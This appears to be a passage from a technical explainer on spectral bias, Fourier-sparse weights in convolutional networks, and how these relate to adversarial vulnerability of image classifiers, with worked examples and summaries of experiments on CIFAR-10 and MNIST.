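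In an experiment with three regions whose densities were in the ratio 1:2:4, the learning speeds had median ratios of 1:1.96:3.89. On an ordinary sphere the effect was weaker than Basri et al. had conjectured. Density ratios of 2, 3 and 4 gave speed ratios of 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99, and they attribute the shortfall to the experiment's sensitivity to sampling. For $d$-dimensional inputs of unit length, they conjecture a learning time proportional to $\kappa^d/p$. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) later used a different method to prove a frequency bias for two-layer networks on nonuniform data.

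This matters for early stopping, which means ending training before the network fits the noise. A network may fit high-frequency noise in a dense region before it fits the low-frequency signal in a sparse one. In an example from Basri and colleagues, a network needed 40 epochs to fit the low frequencies well in the sparse region, and by then it had fitted most of the high-frequency part in the dense region.

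### Varying both frequencies at once

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared image frequencies using the label noise $\sin(2\pi f\,x\cdot V)$ described in the first section. They fixed the function frequency at $f=0.038$, set $V$ to a diagonal wave pattern with image frequency $k$, and trained a new network for each $k$. All six architectures learned the noise most easily when $k$ was low but not zero.

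Low image frequencies may be learned first for three reasons, which may act together. They are common in photographs, so a wave along a low-frequency pattern might be learned faster because it is sampled more densely, as in the theory of Basri et al. The small amplitude of high image frequencies in photographs might itself delay learning them. Convolutional networks might also be biased toward low image frequencies regardless of the data.

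The density explanation is the weakest of these because the theory is about differences between regions of the input space, whereas the experiment measures differences between directions. The density at a point is the same for every wave passing through it, so it gives no reason for one direction to be easier to learn than another. Photographs do vary more along low-frequency patterns than along high-frequency ones, but spread-out points are, if anything, less dense.

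Amplitude has a clearer effect, and a rough calculation shows that it is large. The researchers normalised the pixels, so the total variance of an image is about 3,072, or about 1 for each of its 3,072 perpendicular directions. In an average direction, most images lie within 2 units of the mean. One cycle of the noise spans $1/0.038\approx26$ units, so the data covers about 15% of a cycle. Along the finest patterns, where the spread is below average, the wave is almost a straight line with a slight slope. The number of cycles the images covered varied with $k$, although the function frequency $f$ was the same for every $k$.

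This could also explain why zero was not the easiest image frequency to learn. Overall brightness varies a lot between photographs, so a wave along the uniform pattern may complete several cycles across the data, and spectral bias would make it slower to learn. This is a guess, but we could check it by choosing $f$ separately for each pattern so that the images always span the same number of cycles.

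One could test for the third cause by repeating the experiment with a fully connected network, which has no built-in preference among image frequencies. If low $k$ were still easier to learn, convolution would not be necessary for the effect.

### How papers have joined the two ideas

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, trained a ResNet18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. At several stages of training, they ran an $\ell_\infty$ attack on every test image and took the Fourier transform of each perturbation over pixel positions. Early in training, the perturbations were large and contained mostly low image frequencies. Later they were smaller, and their energy had moved to higher image frequencies. Ortega Caro et al. had predicted this from the frequency principle, which they summarise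 as networks learning "low frequency features" before high ones, and they conclude that adversarial perturbations also reflect the principle.

But the frequency principle concerns function frequency, and they measured image frequency. Linear regression on photographs would produce both of their observations. Its weights at high image frequencies grow late, and the signs of an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation follow the signs of the weights, so the perturbation also gains fine detail late.

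Adding weight at a high frequency can shrink the typical Euclidean distance from an image to a linear predictor's decision boundary. If the predictor has weight only at frequency 1, adding an equal weight at frequency 8 increases the length of $\beta$ by 41%. The typical score increases by less than 1%, because photographs have so little power at frequency 8. The typical distance is the typical score divided by the length of $\beta$, so it falls by 29%.

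The ResNet18 is nonlinear, and its function frequency may well have risen at the same time, as Fridovich-Keil et al. found between classes. We can't tell from the experiment how much either effect contributed. *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju et al., 2024), the journal version of the work, leaves the training-time result out of the main text. It cites the spectral bias paper by Rahaman et al. when explaining why MNIST and FashionMNIST, which have little useful high-frequency content, behave differently from the other datasets. But that explanation is about image frequencies, which spectral bias does not address.

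Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023) also measure image frequency in *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*. For each image they train two masks with entries between 0 and 1. They multiply the image's Fourier coefficients by a mask and feed the filtered image to an already trained classifier. One mask keeps the frequencies the network needs to classify the clean image correctly, and the other keeps those it needs to misclassify the attacked version. An $\ell_1$ penalty pushes the masks to keep as little as possible.

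On CIFAR-10 the two kinds of mask had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.49, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.3 across images. A measure that also detects nonlinear relationships gave a correlation of 0.60 to 0.66. Results were similar on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, for both a ResNet and a vision transformer (a network built on attention instead of convolution).

Basile et al. define spectral bias correctly but then use the term for something else. They describe earlier work with such masks as characterising spectral bias "with a focus on the input space rather than the target function", and call what their own masks show the network's "implicit spectral bias". The masks show which image frequencies a trained classifier relies on, but not the order in which it learned them or how fast its output varies. The sparsity of the masks is not evidence of Fourier-sparse weights either,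 since the penalty would also produce sparse masks for a network with dense weights.

A more ordinary explanation for the correlation is that an attacked image is almost identical to the original, so both masks filter nearly the same Fourier coefficients for the same network. Basile et al. report a permutation test with a p-value of 0.01, so a spectrum common to all photographs is unlikely to explain the correlation, but each image's own spectrum still could.

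The term "spectral bias" is also used for models that learn image statistics. In the linear convolutional denoiser from *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, mentioned earlier in connection with Fourier sparsity, the coefficient at frequency $d$ approaches its final value at a rate proportional to $S_d+\sigma^2$, which is the linear-regression effect with some noise added. Here, "spectral bias" refers to the order in which the model learns image frequencies.

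### Tests that would separate the causes

The image spectrum, the architecture and spectral bias make different predictions when we change the images.

| Change to the data | What linear regression predicts | How to read the result for a real network |
|---|---|---|
| Whiten the images: rescale each image frequency to equal power | All image frequencies approach their final weights at the same rate | If low frequencies still come first, the cause is the architecture or the location of the class information |
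| Shuffle the pixels of every image in the same way | The same order as before, once we undo the shuffle | If a convolutional network's order changes, its architecture contributes |
| Put the class information only at high image frequencies | The model learns it, but slowly | If a network learns it quickly, its architecture can offset the image spectrum |

None of these changes removes spectral bias. A nonlinear network trained on whitened images should still learn $\sin(s\,v\cdot x)$ more slowly for larger $s$.

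Ortega Caro and colleagues ran an experiment close to the one in the last row. They added a fixed class-specific signal to the Fourier coefficients of CIFAR-10 images, in a low, medium or high band of image frequencies. Linear networks reach about 41% accuracy on the unaltered images. Every architecture they tried reached nearly 100% with the signal in the low band, but fully connected and full-width convolutional linear networks stayed at 41% with the signal in the high band.

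This fits the account in which the data set the order, because the fully connected networks have no built-in reason to ignore high image frequencies. But Ortega Caro et al. also made the high-band signal 1,000 times weaker, aiming to match the signal-to-noise ratios of the bands. In a linear model that starts from zero, the added signal's contribution to the first weight update is proportional to its amplitude, so this contribution was also 1,000 times smaller in the high band. They also measured final accuracy, not the order of learning. Architecture matters too, since a linear network with small filters and three hidden layers reached 98% accuracy with the same high-band signal.

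## What do frequency-sparse weights imply for adversarial vulnerability?

Fourier-sparse weights make a linear classifier harder to attack with some kinds of perturbation and easier to attack with others. We can work out which for a two-layer linear convolutional network, because training minimises $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1$, which also determines an image's distance from the decision boundary in one particular norm.

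### Distance to the boundary

The dual norm of $\beta$ is the largest change in a linear predictor's score, $\beta\cdot\delta$, that a perturbation $\delta$ of size 1 can cause:

$$\lVert\beta\rVert_*=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le1}\beta\cdot\delta.$$

A perturbation of size $r$ can therefore change the score by at most $r\lVert\beta\rVert_*$. To reach the decision boundary it has to cancel the whole score, so the distance from $x$ to the boundary is

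$$r(x)=\frac{|\beta\cdot x|}{\lVert\beta\rVert_*}.$$

We can call this the robustness radius of $x$. No smaller perturbation changes the predicted class.

The dual norm depends on which norm measures the attacker's budget. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the most damaging $\delta$ points along $\beta$, and the dual norm is $\lVert\beta\rVert_2$. With a pixel $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker changes every pixel by the full amount, and the dual norm is $\lVert\beta\rVert_1$. An $\ell_1$ budget limits the sum of the absolute changes over all pixels, so the best attack puts the whole budget on the pixel with the largest absolute weight, and the dual norm is $\lVert\beta\rVert_\infty$.

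We can also set the budget in the Fourier domain. The Fourier-$\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is the magnitude of its largest Fourier coefficient, so a bound on it lets the attacker use every image frequency at once, each up to the same limit. The discrete Fourier transform preserves inner products, which gives

$$\beta\cdot\delta=\sum_d\hat\beta[d]\,\hat\delta[d]^*\;\le\;\sum_d|\hat\beta[d]|\qquad\text{if every }|\hat\delta[d]|\le1.$$

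The two sides are equal when each $\hat\delta[d]$ has magnitude 1 and the same phase as $\hat\beta[d]$. This $\delta$ is a real image because its Fourier coefficients come in conjugate pairs, as those of $\beta$ do. The dual norm is therefore $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1$, the same quantity that a two-layer linear convolutional network minimises.

### Small weights in one norm, large distances in another

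Scaling $\beta$ doesn't move the decision boundary, so we can scale any predictor that separates the training data until its smallest value of $y_i\,\beta\cdot x_i$ is 1. The nearest training image is then $1/\lVert\beta\rVert_*$ from the boundary, so the scaled predictor with the smallest dual norm has the largest distance. Faghri and colleagues take this equivalence from a robust optimisation textbook by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski. They call the solution a maximally robust classifier because no other linear classifier can classify every training image correctly under larger perturbations.

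We can therefore use results about implicit bias to work out which perturbations a trained model is maximally robust to. Gradient descent on a fully connected linear network minimises $\lVert\beta\rVert_2$, which makes the model maximally robust to $\ell_2$ perturbations. Coordinate descent minimises $\lVert\beta\rVert_1$, which gives maximal robustness to pixel $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. Sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount at each step, minimises $\lVert\beta\rVert_\infty$ and gives maximal robustness to $\ell_1$ perturbations. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network minimises $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1$, so the trained network is maximally robust to Fourier-$\ell_\infty$ perturbations.

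The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, which means training it on perturbed images. This requires choosing the size $\varepsilon$ of the perturbations in advance, and each step takes more computation than in standard training. In the linear experiments of Faghri and colleagues, adversarial training found the maximally robust classifier only when they set $\varepsilon$ to its largest achievable value. Faghri and colleagues also dispute the hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. They argue that linear models are not inherently vulnerable, and that how robust one can be depends on the dataset.

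### The four-pixel image again

For the training image $x=(2.5,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$, the fully connected network learned $\beta$ in the direction of $x$, and the two-layer convolutional network learned the uniform pattern $(1,1,1,1)$. The image scores 7 under the first predictor and 4 under the second. Dividing each score by the dual norms of its predictor gives the radii below. Coordinate descent would learn $(1,0,0,0)$ because the first pixel is the brightest. The last column gives its radii.

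| Budget for the perturbation | Fully connected, $\beta\propto x$ | Convolutional, $\beta\propto(1,1,1,1)$ | Coordinate descent, $\beta\propto(1,0,0,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 2.65 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Pixel $\ell_\infty$ | 1.75 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Pixel $\ell_1$ | 2.8 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Fourier-$\ell_\infty$ | 1.4 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Fourier-$\ell_1$ | 3.5 | 2 | 5 |

The convolutional network is easier to fool than the fully connected one under an $\ell_2$ or pixel $\ell_\infty$ budget, and harder to fool under a pixel $\ell_1$ or Fourier-$\ell_\infty$ budget. None of the three predictors is the most robust or the least robust in every row. Sparsity in frequency increases robustness under some norms and reduces it under others.

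Darkening every pixel by 1 turns $x$ into $(1.5,-0.5,-0.5,-0.5)$, whose pixels sum to zero, so the convolutional network's score is zero. This perturbation uses only frequency 0, the one frequency the network responds to. Every pixel has to be darkened by 1.75 to bring the fully connected network's score to zero. The smallest Fourier-$\ell_\infty$ perturbation that brings the fully connected network's score to zero lowers only the first pixel, by 2.8. It has a coefficient of magnitude 1.4 at every frequency, and the fully connected network responds to all four. The convolutional network responds to only one, so the first pixel would have to fall by 4 to bring its score to zero.

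The last row of the table covers perturbations with a limit on the sum of their Fourier magnitudes, which an attacker can concentrate in one frequency. The convolutional network is less robust to them than the fully connected one because it relies on a single frequency. Ortega Caro and co-authors had hypothesised robustness to these Fourier-$\ell_1$ perturbations, but Faghri and colleagues note that their own theorem gives robustness to Fourier-$\ell_\infty$ perturbations instead.

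We can convert the guarantee to other norms for any number of pixels $D$. Every Fourier coefficient of $\delta$ satisfies

$$|\hat\delta[d]|\le\lVert\delta\rVert_2,\qquad |\hat\delta[d]|\le\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_1}{\sqrt D},\qquad |\hat\delta[d]|\le\sqrt D\,\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty .$$

If the Fourier-$\ell_\infty$ radius is $r$, the $\ell_2$ radius is therefore at least $r$, the pixel $\ell_1$ radius at least $\sqrt D\,r$, and the pixel $\ell_\infty$ radius at least $r/\sqrt D$. With $D=4$ and $r=2$, these bounds are 2, 4 and 1, equal to the convolutional network's values in the table. For a greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels, $\sqrt D$ is 32, so the guaranteed radius is $r/32$ in pixel $\ell_\infty$ and $32r$ in pixel $\ell_1$.

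Faghri and colleagues point out that a perturbation must exceed the radius in at least one frequency to fool the network, and they give changes to only a few pixels as an example of perturbations that can. But a change to a few pixels spreads thinly over all frequencies, so it has to be very large to exceed the radius in any of them. The network's guarantee is strongest against this kind of attack.

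Most predictors that use all the pixels have nearly as weak a guarantee for pixel $\ell_\infty$ as Fourier-sparse ones, so the weak guarantee doesn't show that Fourier sparsity causes the familiar $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The largest possible $\lVert\beta\rVert_1$ is $\sqrt D\,\lVert\beta\rVert_2$. A single wave reaches about 90% of this maximum, and weights drawn at random from a Gaussian reach about 80%. If the two have the same $\ell_2$ radius, the single wave's pixel $\ell_\infty$ radius is only about 11% smaller.

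### Experiments on linear models

Faghri and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with 100 input dimensions. They drew inputs from a Gaussian, labelled them with a random linear separator, and varied the ratio of dimensions to training points from 1 to 32, so the smallest training sets had about three points. They ran each method for up to 10,000 steps with three random seeds. They then compared the largest perturbation it withstood with the true optimum, which they computed with a convex solver.

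For the $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the most robust models came from the optimiser that the theory predicts and from explicit regularisation with the matching norm. The differences between methods grew with the ratio of dimensions to training points. This makes sense because more predictors fit a smaller training set, so the choice among them matters more.

Explicitly penalising $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1$ reached the optimum for Fourier-$\ell_\infty$ attacks, but a two-layer linear convolutional network trained by gradient descent stayed somewhat below it. In *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, Faghri (2022) ruled out numerical precision, the scaling of the Fourier transform and errors in the convolution code as causes of the gap. Tuning the scale of the initial weights closed the gap in two dimensions, but a good scale was harder to find in 100 dimensions.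 Faghri attributes the gap to finite training time, consistent with what Yun and colleagues had observed, but adds that the original theorem may lack a condition.

The four-pixel image shows how large the effect can be. The earlier calculation for a network trained to a loss of $10^{-5}$ also applies here, with frequency 0 as the strongest, and gives $\hat\beta$ proportional to $(y,1,1,1)$, with $y\approx239$ for small starting weights ($a=0.01$) and $y\approx1.8$ for large ones ($a=1$). The Fourier-$\ell_\infty$ radius is $(2y+3)/(y+3)$, which is 1.99 for the small starting weights, close to the optimum of 2, and 1.37 for the large ones. The network with large starting weights is therefore slightly less robust than the fully connected one (1.4), even though, by the theorem, it should eventually be the most robust in this norm.

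### Fourier attacks on CIFAR-10 networks

Faghri and colleagues also ran Fourier-$\ell_\infty$ attacks on about 25 nonlinear CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. Some were adversarially trained with $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_2$ perturbations, others were trained only to withstand ordinary image corruptions, and one had standard training. For each network they looked for the largest perturbation that lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point. The networks trained only on corruptions did about as well as the adversarially trained ones, so training against pixel-norm attacks gave no special protection in this norm, at least at small perturbation sizes.

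Every network had almost zero accuracy at a perturbation size of 20/255, partly because the attack is strong. A perturbation that uses the full budget at every frequency changes the pixels by 20/255 in root mean square and has a Euclidean length of about 4.3. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255, a standard size for CIFAR-10, has a length of at most 1.7. Faghri and colleagues describe perturbations of size 20/255 as still perceptually small.

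When the attack was restricted to a band of image frequencies, high-frequency perturbations succeeded against the standard network at 8/255, but low-frequency ones needed 50/255. The theorem for linear convolutional networks does not predict this difference, because the Fourier-$\ell_\infty$ budget and the penalty $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1$ both treat all frequencies alike.

### Full-width networks on CIFAR-10

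The linear experiments used random data. Ortega Caro and colleagues compared fully connected and full-width convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the spectra of the weights and of the perturbations that fooled the networks.

| Linear network | $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1$ | $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_2$ | $\lVert\hat\delta\rVert_1$ | $\lVert\hat\delta\rVert_2$ | Rank correlation of $\hat\beta$ and $\hat\delta$ |
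|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 2,232 | 547 | 506 | 20.8 | 0.35 |
| Full-width convolutional, one hidden layer | 1,598 | 545 | 376 | 17.5 | 0.28 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 2,168 | 554 | 504 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| Full-width convolutional, three hidden layers | 1,418 | 523 | 265 | 17.1 | 0.27 |

With one hidden layer, the two networks have weights of almost the same Euclidean length, but the convolutional network's $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1$ is 28% smaller. This matches the pattern in Gunasekar and colleagues' theorem, although the theorem's assumptions do not hold here, because the classifiers have ten outputs and the linear models, with only about 41% test accuracy, almost certainly do not separate the training images. If the two networks gave an image the same score, the convolutional one would have a Fourier-$\ell_\infty$ radius 1.4 times as large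 and almost the same $\ell_2$ radius. Ortega Caro and colleagues did not run a Fourier-$\ell_\infty$ attack, so this prediction is untested on their networks.

The perturbations are also sparser in frequency for the convolutional network. Part of the drop in $\lVert\hat\delta\rVert_1$ from 506 to 376 occurs because the perturbations that fooled the convolutional network were about 16% shorter. Dividing by $\lVert\hat\delta\rVert_2$ to remove the effect of length shrinks the drop from 26% to 12%. With three hidden layers, the drop after this division is still 36%.

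The rank correlations between the spectra of the weights and of the perturbations are modest. Ortega Caro and colleagues had expected $\delta$ to be proportional to $\beta$ in a linear model, and they suggest that a successful attack may need only a few of the directions the model has learned. The correlation may also be weaker for two other reasons. First, with ten classes, an attack follows the difference between the weights of two classes, so its spectrum should be compared with the spectrum of that difference, not of one class's weights. Second, proportionality holds for $\ell_2$ attacks, but an $\ell_\infty$ attack follows the signs of the weights, which can have a very different spectrum. For example, the four-pixel predictor $(2.5,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$ uses every frequency, but all its signs are positive, so the $\ell_\infty$ perturbation against it is uniform and uses only frequency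 0.

An $\ell_\infty$ attack of up to 8/255 succeeded 100% of the time on every linear network, whether fully connected or convolutional, so sparse weights gave no useful protection in this norm. Because the success rates are identical, comparing the networks' robustness would require measuring the smallest perturbations that work on each.

ReLU networks showed similar differences. The perturbations against the fully connected network had a $\lVert\hat\delta\rVert_1$ of 534, compared with 405 for the full-width convolutional one, and the attack again succeeded every time. In the journal version, Caro and colleagues also compared the norms on CIFAR-100, MNIST, FashionMNIST and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and reported that the perturbations followed the same pattern as the weights.

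### A hidden shortcut

Ortega Caro and colleagues also hid sparse frequency features in the data to test whether convolutional networks prefer them. The set-up matched the frequency-band experiment in the previous section, except that the faint class-specific signal occupied a random 20% or 10% of the Fourier coefficients instead of a single band. A network that detects the signal can classify the images without using what they depict. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

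| Network | No shortcut | Shortcut in 20% of coefficients | Shortcut in 10% of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, linear | 40.8 | 53.3 | 45.3 |
| Full-width convolutional, linear | 41.8 | 70.3 | 79.6 |
| Narrow-filter convolutional, linear | 41.8 | 97.3 | 92.3 |
| Fully connected, ReLU | 48.5 | 59.6 | 54.9 |
| Full-width convolutional, ReLU | 52.4 | 79.5 | 87.2 |
| Narrow-filter convolutional, ReLU | 56.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 |

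The comparison between fully connected and full-width networks fits the theory well. Making the shortcut sparser removes about half of its energy, and the fully connected networks did worse as a result. The full-width networks did better, as expected of networks that favour a few strong frequencies over many weak ones.

The networks with narrow filters are a problem for this reading, because they used the shortcut best in every case but their weights were not the sparsest in frequency. The linear one with a single hidden layer had a $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_1$ of 2,623, higher than the fully connected network's 2,232. Something other than Fourier sparsity must explain at least part of their success. One possibility is that the shortcut was mostly high-frequency. In a 32 × 32 transform, only 81 of the 1,024 coefficients have at most four cycles in each direction, so a random choice of coefficients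 lands mostly at higher frequencies. Photographs have little power at those frequencies, and narrow filters are biased towards them, for reasons a later section explains. The test with separate frequency bands avoids this ambiguity, and it is the only shortcut test that Caro and colleagues kept in the journal version.

The shortcut test measures which features a network learns, so its connection to adversarial examples is indirect. A network that relies on a faint pattern should be easy to fool by adding the faint pattern of another class, but Ortega Caro and colleagues do not report attacking the networks they trained on the altered images.

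### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee holds for two-layer networks. With three or more layers, the penalty $\lVert\hat\beta\rVert_{2/L}$ is no longer a norm, because it violates the triangle inequality. For $L=3$, the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each have size 1, but their sum has size $2^{3/2}\approx2.83$. Every dual norm is a norm, so this penalty isn't the dual of any attack budget. A smaller penalty therefore doesn't imply a larger distance in any norm.

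Training may also fail to reach the smallest penalty, as when the three-layer network in the earlier example learned the alternating predictor $\beta=\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1)$ for the image $(2.5,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0.5)$. The radii of this predictor are 1 for $\ell_2$, 0.5 for pixel $\ell_\infty$, 2 for pixel $\ell_1$, and 1 for both Fourier budgets. In every row of the table, these are half the two-layer network's values and also lower than the fully connected network's, so this predictor is the most vulnerable of the three in all five norms. It is vulnerable because the network settled on a frequency at which the image is weak. Sparsity can't be the reason, since the uniform predictor also uses a single frequency.

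Even with two layers, the theorem covers only the training images. Both four-pixel predictors put the new image $(2,\,0,\,-1,\,-0.5)$ in the positive class, but its Fourier-$\ell_\infty$ radius is 0.25 for the convolutional network and 0.85 for the fully connected one. At the training image, the convolutional network had the larger radius. Faghri and colleagues acknowledge that they guarantee correct classification only near the training set, and that robustness on new images would require assumptions about the data distribution.

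For nonlinear networks there is no such theorem. The formula for the radius survives in one special case, as Faghri and colleagues show. If a network is exactly linear in a region around $x$ that reaches as far as the decision boundary, the distance is

$$r(x)=\frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_*},$$

with the gradient in place of $\beta$. A ReLU network is linear in patches, but the boundary may lie several patches away, where the slope is different. A network can even have an almost flat score around the training images and drop steeply a little further out, in which case the formula gives a reassuring number that is wrong. And nobody has proved that training makes the gradient's Fourier coefficients small in the $\ell_1$ norm, which is what a nonlinear version of the guarantee would need.

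## What does spectral bias imply for adversarial vulnerability?

Spectral bias doesn't guarantee a robust decision boundary. If a network fits the low frequencies of its target function first, its output should change slowly as the image changes. But we can't conclude that an attacker needs a large perturbation without also knowing how large the network's scores are.

### The argument that it should help

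Differentiating the inverse Fourier transform of $f$ multiplies each wave by $ik$. This gives

$$\nabla f(x)=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^D}\int ik\,\tilde f(k)\,e^{ik\cdot x}\,dk,\qquad \lvert\nabla f(x)\rvert\le\frac{1}{(2\pi)^D}\int\lvert k\rvert\,\lvert\tilde f(k)\rvert\,dk.$$

Suppose $f$ contains no function frequency above $K$, and let $A$ be the total amplitude of its waves, $(2\pi)^{-D}\int|\tilde f(k)|\,dk$. The slope of $f$ is then at most $KA$ everywhere. A perturbation therefore needs a Euclidean length of at least $|f(x)|/(KA)$ to bring the score of an image $x$ to zero.

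For the function $\sin(50\,u\cdot x)$ from the first section, $K=50$ and $A=1$. The bound on the slope is 50, and the function reaches it. An image at a peak of the wave has a score of 1, so it must be at least $1/50=0.02$ from the decision boundary. Its true distance is $\pi/100\approx0.031$. For $\sin(5\,u\cdot x)$, both distances are ten times as large.

On this argument a network should be most robust early in training and lose robustness as it adds faster waves. (When Rahaman and colleagues call low frequencies more robust, they mean robust to random changes in the weights. Their experiment did not perturb the input.)

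### A linear function can still be fragile

A linear function has function frequency zero, but the bound doesn't make it robust. The wave $\sin(s\,\beta\cdot x)/s$ approaches $\beta\cdot x$ as $s$ goes to zero. Its frequency is $K=s|\beta|$ and its amplitude is $A=1/s$, so the bound on its slope, $KA$, equals $|\beta|$ for every $s$.

The slope can be large enough to matter. Take a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of $+0.05$ or $-0.05$. An attacker who changes every pixel by 8/255, following the signs of the weights, moves the score by

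$$3{,}072\times0.05\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx4.8.$$

Whether 4.8 is large depends on the scores of ordinary images. If their pixels varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the attack could flip the classification of nearly every image.

Pixels in photographs are not independent, so the typical score depends on which image patterns the weights respond to. Function frequency doesn't distinguish the classifiers $u\cdot x$ (1 cycle per width) and $v\cdot x$ (15 cycles), because it is zero for both. A given $\ell_\infty$ budget can also move both scores by the same amount, because $\lVert u\rVert_1=\lVert v\rVert_1$. But if amplitudes in photographs fall in proportion to image frequency, a typical photograph's score is 15 times smaller on $v\cdot x$, so the photograph lies 15 times closer to the boundary.

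### Fitting wrong labels

Function frequency matters more when some training labels are wrong. If a mislabelled image lies at distance $d$ from a correctly labelled one, and the network has to output $+1$ on one and $-1$ on the other, its slope must reach at least $2/d$ somewhere between them, so by the gradient bound $KA$ must be at least $2/d$. With a limited amplitude, the network can fit the wrong label only by using high function frequencies, which it learns later because of spectral bias.

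Wrong labels can do a lot of damage once a network has fitted them. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved this for any classifier that fits its training labels perfectly. In a simplified version of their theorem, the images fall into $N$ equally likely balls of radius $\rho$, each containing a single class, and every training label is wrong with probability $\eta$. If there are at least

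$$m=\frac{N}{\eta}\ln\frac N\delta$$

training images, then with probability $1-\delta$ an attacker with a budget of $2\rho$ can fool the classifier on every image. The reason is that a training set this large almost certainly puts a mislabelled image in every ball. Any other image in the ball is within $2\rho$ of it, and the classifier gives the wrong answer there. With ten balls, 1% of labels wrong and $\delta=0.05$, about 5,300 training images are enough.

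The theorem applies to classifiers of any function frequency. It counts an image as vulnerable even if the nearest error is a single isolated point, which an attacker might struggle to find. Photographs may also need a very large number of small balls, which would make the required $m$ impractically large. Sanyal et al. therefore also tested trained networks.

One experiment used a toy dataset of 4,000 training examples, each a copy of one of two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1, with Gaussian noise added. A fraction of the labels were flipped. With little noise, a four-layer network could not memorise the wrong labels, and both its test error and its adversarial error stayed low. With noise of variance 1, it fitted every label. For a range of flip rates, its test error then stayed close to zero while its error under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 64/255 jumped. On the full MNIST dataset, a convolutional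 network's adversarial error also rose much faster than its test error.

The timing in the toy experiment is consistent with spectral bias. By step 20 the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones, and there were far fewer adversarial examples than at step 160, when it had fitted both. Most of the adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class. In the MNIST experiment of Rahaman et al., the network also fitted high-frequency label noise after the digits. However, Sanyal et al. did not measure function frequency, and a network might fit wrong labels late because there are few of them.

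When Sanyal et al. assigned random labels to 15% of MNIST, a normally trained network fitted all the random labels, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit the labels of 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But if they used all 60,000 training images, about 8,100 labels were wrong, so the adversarially trained network still fitted nearly 90% of the wrong labels. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a stronger link between fitted noise and adversarial error. Its experiments suggest that people's natural labelling mistakes do less harm than uniformly random ones.

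### Noise can do the damage at function frequency zero

Fitting noise doesn't always require high function frequencies. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies linear regression with noisy labels and more weights than training examples. Under the paper's conditions, as the number of examples grows, the shortest weight vector that fits every label exactly has an ordinary error on new data that goes to zero, but its error under an $\ell_2$ attack of any fixed size goes to infinity.

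A rough calculation shows how. Suppose each input has, besides its informative part, a long tail of directions with tiny variances $\lambda_j$ that add up to $T$. In so many dimensions, the tails of different inputs are nearly perpendicular and each has a squared length of about $T$. The regression can therefore fit the noise $\epsilon_i$ on each label separately, by adding $\epsilon_i/T$ times the tail of $x_i$ to the weights. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the added weights have

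$$\text{squared length}\approx\frac{n\sigma^2}{T},\qquad \text{extra squared error on new inputs}\approx\frac{n\sigma^2\sum_j\lambda_j^2}{T^2}.$$

With 100 examples, noise of variance 1 and a million tail directions of variance $10^{-6}$, the total tail variance $T$ is 1. The extra error is 0.0001, too small to detect with an ordinary test. The added weights have length 10, so a perturbation of length 0.1 can change the prediction by 1, which is one standard deviation of the noise.

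The effect disappears without label noise, because the solution is then a projection of the true weights and so is never longer than they are. Hao and Zhang also show that, under further conditions, no amount of ridge regularisation (a penalty on the squared length of the weights) makes both errors small. They prove a similar result for two-layer networks in the lazy regime.

The linear model always has function frequency zero, so spectral bias plays no role in its adversarial vulnerability. The attack works because the weights are large in directions where the data barely vary. In photographs, those directions are mostly high image frequencies.

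### When a robust boundary needs higher frequencies

Correct labels can cause trouble too, if the simplest boundary that separates the classes passes too close to the images. Sanyal et al. prove that this can happen with points near a grid in the plane. Put one class at the points $(a,a)$ and the other at $(a,a+1)$, for whole numbers $a$. Two functions that separate them are

$$f_1(x)=2x_1-2x_2+1,\qquad f_2(x)=\cos(\pi x_1)\cos(\pi x_2).$$

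Both $f_1$ and $f_2$ equal $+1$ on the first class and $-1$ on the second. The boundary of $f_1$ is a straight line at a distance of 0.354 from every point, and no straight line can be farther from all of them. The boundary of $f_2$ consists of horizontal and vertical lines halfway between the grid points, at a distance of 0.5. So $f_2$ is 41% more robust, but its function frequency is $\sqrt2\,\pi\approx4.4$, compared with zero for $f_1$. A strong preference for low function frequencies would lead to $f_1$.

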